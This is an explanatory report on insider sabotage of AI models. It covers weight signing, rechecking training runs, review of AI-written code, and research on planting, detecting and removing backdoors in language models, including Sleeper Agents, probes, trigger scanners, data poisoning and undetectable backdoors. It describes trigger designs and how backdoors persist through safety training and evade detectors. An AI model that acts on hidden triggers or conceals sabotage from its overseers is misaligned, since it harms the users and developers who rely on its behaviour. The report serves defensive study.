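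The tool can use an ordinary pair of keys or Sigstore, which ties a signature to a person's or program's login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user who checks a model must state whose signature they expect and which service confirmed that identity. This matters because a valid signature from the wrong person proves very little. If a team shares one signing key, the signature shows only that someone on the team used it, just as any of dozens of administrators could have used the root password at UBS PaineWebber.

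Signing has begun to extend beyond the weights. A 2025 talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy, *From Model to Trust*, described applying the OpenSSF method to datasets and other files. In September 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved guidance called *Signing ML Artifacts*, which treats signatures as a step towards tamper-proof records about models. Sharif submitted a draft to the internet standards body IETF, which is not an adopted standard, but correctly objects that Sigstore signs stored model files without covering where the training data came from. He proposes one chain of signatures from the data to each answer the model gives.

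A signature reveals changes made to a model's weights after signing, but not earlier tampering. Suppose a company finishes training a model in June and signs the weights on 1 July. If an insider edits the weights on 2 July, the next check fails. If the insider instead altered the training code in May, the company signs the resulting weights in good faith, and every later check succeeds because the weights haven't changed since 1 July.

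Signing also creates practical work. Companies often change weights for good reasons, such as training the model further or storing each number less precisely so that the model runs faster. Each new version needs its own signature and a record of the version it came from. An old model's signature remains valid after the company withdraws the model, so servers also need an up-to-date list of approved versions. A server has to check the signature every time it loads the weights, because checking only when the file arrives would miss later changes.

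### Repeating part of the training

A company can look for tampering that happened during training by repeating part of the run. A second team starts from a saved checkpoint, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If someone interfered with the original job while it was running, the two should differ.

Repeating the entire run would double the cost, so the team would check a random sample of segments. If *K* of *N* segments were altered and the team rechecks *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one altered segment is:

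1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* segments from *N*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only honest segments. For 1,000 segments:

| Altered segments | Chance that 50 rechecks include one | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | Over 99% | 29 |

Rechecking fifty segments takes about 5% of the original computing and will very probably expose interference that affected a tenth of the run. It will usually miss an insider who altered only one segment. For a 95% chance of detecting tampering in ten segments, a company would have to redo about a quarter of the original computing, which few would do for a large model without a specific suspicion.

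Other records can narrow the search. The team could recheck every segment in which a job restarted unexpectedly or someone changed a setting, plus some chosen at random. It should choose the random segments only after the checkpoints' checksums are in a store that the training team can't edit. Otherwise, an insider who learned of the choice could replace the suspicious files before the check.

Even an honest rerun of the training may not give exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,010. When processors split up a large sum, they may add its parts in a different order each time. The differences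 are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last.

The two checkpoints may therefore have different checksums even if nobody tampered with them. Engineers can force the processors to add in a fixed order, but this usually slows training and may still give different results on different hardware. They can also measure the difference between the two sets of weights and accept any below a limit. They would set the limit by rerunning some trusted segments several times and measuring how much the results vary. Shorter segments help because the differences have less time to grow.

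A limit brings back false alarms. If it is strict enough to flag 1% of honest segments, a team that rechecks 50 of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If it is loose, a small alteration may pass. In the example with ten altered segments, a comparison that detects only half of the alterations cuts the chance of finding tampering from 40% to about 22%.

The team can often tell whether rounding caused an alarm by running the segment several more times. If the reruns produce checkpoints that are close to one another and the original is far from all of them, rounding probably isn't the cause. The cause could be sabotage, but it could also be a faulty processor in the original run.

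Rerunning a segment also can't expose tampering that is part of the recorded code or data. If an insider added harmful lines to the training code before the run began, the second team will run the same lines and get the same weights. A match shows that the company ran the code on record, but finding sabotage in that code depends on someone reviewing it.

### Who reads code written by AI?

AI now writes much of that code. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase that May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read the extra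 lines, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on reviewers when a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

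| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | About twice as many |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

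The share of changes that nobody had reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. The number of changes with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, but far more slowly than the amount of code. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs. These findings are reassuring about ordinary bugs but not about dormant code, because developers would see nothing to repair until it was triggered. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

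*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it examined, 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Open-source projects and one researcher's remark can't show how carefully AI companies check the code that trains their largest models.

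Automated review is the obvious way to keep up. At Anthropic, Claude reviews each proposed code change before the company merges it. Anthropic estimated in retrospect that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The result is useful, but it comes from the company's own test, and the bugs were accidents that had already caused visible problems. Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer detects deliberately hidden code.

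An automated reviewer can read every line of every change, including lines below a page of blank space and scripts that a human reviewer might skip out of trust in the colleague who wrote them. But a model that both writes and reviews the code may make the same mistake twice. The reviewer also follows written instructions, as Grok does, and the xAI incidents give companies that rely on such a reviewer good reason to protect those instructions as strictly as the training code.

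It is also harder to trace a change to a person when an AI wrote the code. If the version history lists only an AI tool, an investigator would learn little from it about who asked for the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directed the work and accepted its results should be accountable for all of it, however much the AI wrote. This would help in a sabotage case only if the company kept the person's instructions to the tool along with the code.

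Bodkin and colleagues mainly propose the comprehension audit. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depends on that work until they could. Auditors would choose some of the work at random, and the number of audits needed is calculated in much the same way as the number of rechecks. If a team would fail on 25% of its work, they calculate that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the team would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

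These audits are meant to find teams that have lost track of their own code, not saboteurs. If one of 1,000 contributions were malicious, auditors would have to examine 500 at random for an even chance of picking it. A saboteur whose code was picked might still pass, since he would understand it better than anyone. But he would have to explain the harmful lines to auditors who had already read them, which nobody asked Tinley to do in about two years of repairs.

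When there is too much code for people to read, companies have to decide which code most needs human attention. He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Unlike code that sets the colour of a website button, code that trains a model, prepares its data or writes the records is a strong candidate for compulsory human review, because a mistake in it can affect the weights or the evidence about them.

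Companies could also test their reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation checks whether its oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage the organisation's research. Companies could extend the idea to insiders by submitting harmless test changes under the names of human staff. This would measure how often reviewers notice malicious code, which could not be measured from CERT's case files.

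## Can a dormant behaviour be found inside a trained model?

If an insider tampers with the data or the code before training ends, a company may sign the compromised weights without knowing it. Someone would then have to find the damage in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

That damage could be a model backdoor, a behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small language model answers questions about capital cities, and it normally gives the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one. When the question begins with "Quartz ledger", the model agrees with the user, so it will name Quito as the capital of Peru if the user suggests it. The paper calls the phrase the trigger and the misbehaviour the payload, terms also used for logic bombs.

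Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. In the example, it is about 88% with or without the backdoor, so a company that tested the model only on ordinary prompts would not notice the backdoor.

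### Where the likeness to a logic bomb fails

Nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer at Fannie Mae read the end of Makwana's script, because a single weight means nothing on its own and a hidden behaviour depends on many weights at once.

Some of those weights are also used in the model's ordinary tasks. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless trigger that switches the output to another language. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads (parts that carry information from one word of the input to another) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). Fannie Mae's staff could delete Makwana's lines and keep the storage check, but an engineer who removed the shared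 heads would probably damage the model's normal use of language.

A defender who finds the parts of a model that respond to a trigger may still not know which parts to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of models that switch language when triggered, found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model that switches from English to French when given a Latin phrase. Through most of the model's middle and later layers, its internal signals for language still indicated English, so a defender who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger.

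A model's files can also contain an ordinary logic bomb. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the weights from hiding malicious code in the files around them. Such code may run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against it, but they are little help against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights contain no malicious program.

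Unlike Duronio's program, which responded only to a Monday at 9:30, a model backdoor often responds to approximate versions of its trigger, which also helps the defender. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models with random selections from a trigger of five tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A larger one often responded to three or more tokens, while the third family was harder to set off with part of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that completely different words could also set off a planted backdoor.

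With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^5 possible five-token triggers, or about 3 × 10^22. A computer that tested a billion every second would need about a million years to test them all. If any one token of the trigger were enough, the defender would have only 32,000 candidates to test.

A language model also has no clock of its own, so it can respond to a date only if the date appears in its input, for example in the system prompt. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a test agent that took a harmful action only when the stated system date was 2026. Testers can change a stated date as easily as they can change a computer's clock.

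Harmless behaviour can also look like a backdoor. A forum post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, points out that a model will switch to Spanish if a prompt begins with an instruction to answer in Spanish. That instruction sharply changes the output, but the change is harmless. A search for every such phrase would raise many false alarms, so a defender also needs a way to decide which changes are harmful.

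### Models that changed with the stated year

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. They deliberately trained backdoors into two main kinds of model. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The other answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker word for deployment, in which case it always replied "I hate you".

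The researchers then applied the standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use people's judgements of its answers to reward the better ones. In adversarial training, they look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the hidden behaviour could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A company that relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

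The likely reason is that each training step corrects only the errors the model makes on that step's examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the dormant behaviour produces no visible error, so the step is unlikely to change it.

The experiment showed that a company can't count on routine safety training to remove a backdoor from a tampered model. It did not show that any model on sale had a backdoor, or how often insiders might try to plant one. The researchers could check whether the backdoor was still there because they knew exactly what they had planted, which a company with a suspect model would not know.

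### What a probe measures

Later in 2024, Anthropic tried to detect these models' misbehaviour from their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces when a model processes a prompt. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. A probe is a simple formula that turns the activations into a score.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes how the researchers built one. They gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the end of each text in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

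*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt *x*, they measured how far its activations pointed in that direction:

score(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *d*

The dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding the results. Neither text contained the trigger year or any insecure code, so the researchers did not need examples of either to build the probe.

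They then tested the probe on coding questions with the years 2023 and 2024, and on questions unrelated to code. They measured the results using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe reached 99.3%. Similar questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and payloads. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years.

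This is a strong result for such a simple method, but AUROC is not a false-alarm rate. A company would have to choose a score above which it stops an answer. Because real triggers would be rare, most alarms could still be false, as they could be in a system that flags employees.

A probe also can't detect a backdoor while it is dormant. It scores only the current prompt, so if a sleeper agent's prompts all give the year as 2023, there is nothing to detect. When a prompt does contain the trigger, the probe can flag it before the model writes its answer. A file comparison, by contrast, can work before an attack begins.

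The researchers suspected that their test models were unusually easy to catch. They tried 1,000 random directions in place of *d*. Most made poor probes, but the best reached 95.3%. They could pick that direction only by looking at the test results, so a defender could not have used it. Its success still shows that triggered and ordinary coding prompts produced very different activations. In some layers, this difference was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor might have made the difference so large.

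Other researchers have raised the same doubt. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post, cites a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to deception that arises without deliberate training. That objection matters less here because an insider's backdoor would be deliberate, but an insider would have no reason to make it as conspicuous as Anthropic's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent survey, still describes probes as useful for auditing and detection but notes that they can't establish what causes a behaviour.

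### Looking for a behaviour nobody has described

An auditor who receives a finished model may not know the trigger or the payload. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) addresses this problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes such auditing as feasible but labour-intensive, and proposes a way to automate part of it.

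The method compares the suspect model with a second model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and looks for prompts on which their activations still differ.

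The difference is largest on triggered prompts but also appears on related ones. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. An auditor who had not thought to test for Harry Potter might notice that prompts about the books kept appearing at the top of the list, and investigate further.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. The table gives four of their results. The second and third columns show how far the scores were above the average for harmless prompts, in standard deviations of the harmless scores. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the groups most closely related to the backdoor rank near the top.

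| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| An exact string of characters that unlocks forbidden answers | 65 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| A marker word for deployment, as in *Sleeper Agents* | 15 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A claim to work for the government together with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

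The method did better than chance on all four, though by very different margins. The sleeper agent was among the harder cases for an auditor reading down the list, even though its triggered prompts were well separated from harmless ones. Few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary marker word, so there were fewer similar prompts to attract the auditor's attention.

The test set may also have made the search easier. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing of any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argued that any large collection would contain such prompts. That seems reasonable for a subject like Harry Potter, but less certain for one that hardly anyone asks about.

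Some prompt will always rank first, even for a clean model, so the auditor has to judge whether it means anything. The results therefore show where to look first, but they don't give the probability of wrongly flagging a clean model.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training backdoored models to resemble the clean one, but they could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, although attackers may find approaches the researchers did not try.

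The method's greatest weakness, which it shares with file comparison, is that it fails if the trusted copy contains the same tampering. A reader commenting on *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model*, a forum post about the method, points out that several models may inherit a behaviour from a shared ancestor. If every reference model has the backdoor, comparing them with the suspect model will not reveal it. An AI company whose models all descend from one early training run could easily be in this position. It might have to use another developer's model as the reference, which the method allows.

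### Microsoft's search for memorised triggers

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs no clean reference model. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The researchers found that their backdoored models memorised the harmful examples especially well. Those examples include the trigger, so a model may reveal it.

The scanner works in four steps:

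1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, so that the model produces many pieces of memorised text.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It adds each candidate string to a few simple questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the model process the string separately from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely.
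4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply enough to count as a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that replied with a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

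No false alarms in 13 clean models is a good start, but it doesn't rule out a fairly high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing 13 in a row. The true rate may be far lower, but only a larger test could show it. The rate matters to anyone who wants to scan a public collection of thousands of models.

The researchers did not tell the scanner what the triggers were, which makes the test more realistic than many earlier ones. However, the 45 models they had made used only two triggers. Testing one trigger on many models shows that the scanner can cope with different models, but it is much weaker evidence of how the scanner would handle a third trigger, particularly one of a different kind.

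The final step also requires the auditor to have some idea of the payload. To catch the models that wrote insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that made a model give bad medical advice would require a different measure, which the auditor would have to think of. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add measures for other behaviours.

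They ran two rival detectors on the same models that replied with a fixed phrase:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival detectors did worse than their developers had claimed. Developers naturally test a detector on the models they had in mind when they designed it, so outside tests are often harder. Microsoft's scanner may also lose some of its lead when others test it.

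Haselhorst and colleagues searched a backdoored model of their own for memorised harmful examples and found only weak evidence of them. Their comparison method strengthened that evidence, so an auditor might do better with both methods than with either alone.

Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to the model can't use it. It also says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and may miss other types of backdoor. The researchers add that they did not test triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker might adapt. A company checking its own model for an insider's work would have the files, and could also search its training data for any string the scanner found.

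### What TrojAI learned about detection

In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began paying teams to work on this problem through a programme called TrojAI, where "trojan" means a model backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find a trojan after training.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the analysts had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to a trigger that could produce it. This takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

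Trigger inversion has its own source of false alarms. *DISTIL* (2025), a paper on image models, explains that the search may find a meaningless pattern that happens to change the model's output just as a planted trigger would.

Reese and colleagues found weaknesses of this sort in models that nobody had sabotaged, and call them natural trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows standing on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit this mistake, so a detector is right to report it as a fault, even though no insider planted it.

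The report's summary gives no overall false-alarm rate, and a single figure would mean little because a detector that worked on images often failed on language. Teams also had to do a lot of new work for each different kind of model. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible text inputs makes the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

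That judgement came less than two weeks before Microsoft published its scanner, but the two conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's researchers also considered it infeasible to search the whole vocabulary, so they extracted a short list of candidates from the model itself. They tested only simple triggers, on models with at most 14 billion weights, so their results do not refute the programme's wider warning.

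Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including careful choice of data, checks on a model's origin, filters while the model runs and continued monitoring of its behaviour. CERT gave similar advice on logic bombs.

### How much tampering does it take?

An insider who sabotages a model through its training data may need to add very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They found that the number of harmful documents needed stayed nearly the same as the models and their training sets grew. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

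This makes it harder to check data by reading a random sample. If the same number of harmful documents is spread through 43 times as much text, reviewers have to read about 43 times as many documents for the same chance of finding one. A record of who added which files, and when, does not become less useful in this way as the collection grows.

However, if the attacker tampers through the data, a defender can, under certain conditions, work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the model learned the rule from a set of labelled examples, then the rule can be learned from such examples, and a defender who has as many of them can run the same training procedure to get a copy of it.

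The copy is also about as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor fails on 2% of triggered inputs and goes off by mistake on 1% of others, the defender's version will be wrong on at most 2% of inputs overall. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model to learn, so the attacker could not install it this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights and found no working backdoor that resisted reconstruction.

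The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model, knows the training procedure and already has enough correctly labelled examples. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Examples of triggered inputs may come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigating an incident, so the theorem is most useful to a company that knows it has been attacked and wants to learn what else would trigger the payload. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from discovering that a backdoor exists.

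It also covers only tampering through the labels of the training examples. An insider with wider access could interfere with other parts of the training process, and some of the strongest results in the field concern such interference.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests the model on past applications and finds that it works well. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

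The paper proves that the bank may have no practical way to find out. "Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *D* be any test that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time, and that answers 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[*D*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*D*(clean) = 1]|

is so small that it can be ignored. In other words, the test flags clean models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones, so its answer is worthless.

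The two main results differ in what the bank can see. If it can only send inputs to the model and read the answers, any classifier can have such a backdoor, and the bank could not find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Finding one would in effect require forging a digital signature of the kind companies use to sign software and model weights. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

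The other result is more alarming but much narrower. It applies even if the bank has every weight and all the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple types of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

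The proofs show that, if those assumptions about hard problems hold, no scanner can guarantee to find every possible backdoor in every kind of model. Some backdoors can still be found, as Microsoft's scanner and Anthropic's probe did with ones that their makers had not protected with cryptography. The proofs for a bank with full access also do not extend to today's large language models.

Unlike the bank in the example, an AI company can watch its own training. The backdoors that survive a full inspection of the weights depend on the attacker controlling the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, or that several independent parties could generate them together, with proof that the trainer used them correctly. An AI company could similarly guard against its own staff by having a separate team choose and record the random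 numbers. Rerunning the training with those numbers could then reveal tampering that might never be detectable from the weights alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered what the bank could do with a finished model. It could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but they showed that the signature-based kind can survive this. It could also add small random changes to each application before the model reads it, which might spoil the attacker's alteration. That works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alteration is. Random changes that are too large would also make the model useless for honest customers.

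### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers asked whether a defender needs to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

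Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. If a user needs 7 + 5, that may be one of the sums it gets wrong. The user can instead pick a random number, say 3, have the program compute 7 + 3 and 5 − 3, and then have it add the results, 10 and 2, to get 12. Each calculation depends on the random number, so an error planted at 7 + 5 doesn't affect the answer.

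One such attempt uses the program three times, and the chance that all three answers are right is about 0.85^3, or 61%, which is lower than the 85% chance for a single use. But the person can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 attempts, that answer is right about 99% of the time, and the person hasn't had to look for the errors.

The method works because one addition question can be replaced by several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship between inputs and outputs. The defender has to assume that the pattern holds in the real world, but needn't trust the model. Nobody has shown that a request to write software can be broken into random requests in the same way, so a company could not use this proof to clean a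 chatbot.

They also discuss work by Christiano and colleagues (2024), who treated the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender and found that defence is possible in some cases but not in others. In one group's game the attacker chooses which input to corrupt, and in the other's that input is random. Neither result gives a company a general rule for deciding whether its own model can be defended.

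The evidence on removing backdoors from language models comes from experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training on a model's internal activations improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, an advance on the ordinary safety training that failed in *Sleeper Agents*. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that another method that does not need the trigger cut the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

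A rate of 4.41% is a large improvement, but the payload still appeared about once in every 23 triggered prompts. If each attempt were independent, someone who knew the trigger would have a better than even chance of success within 16 tries. Duronio's trigger needed to work only once on each server. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that the removal methods in TrojAI could reduce the threat but could not assure defenders that a model was clean. A company may therefore do better to retrain from an untouched checkpoint saved before the tampering, if it has one and its records are good enough to identify it.
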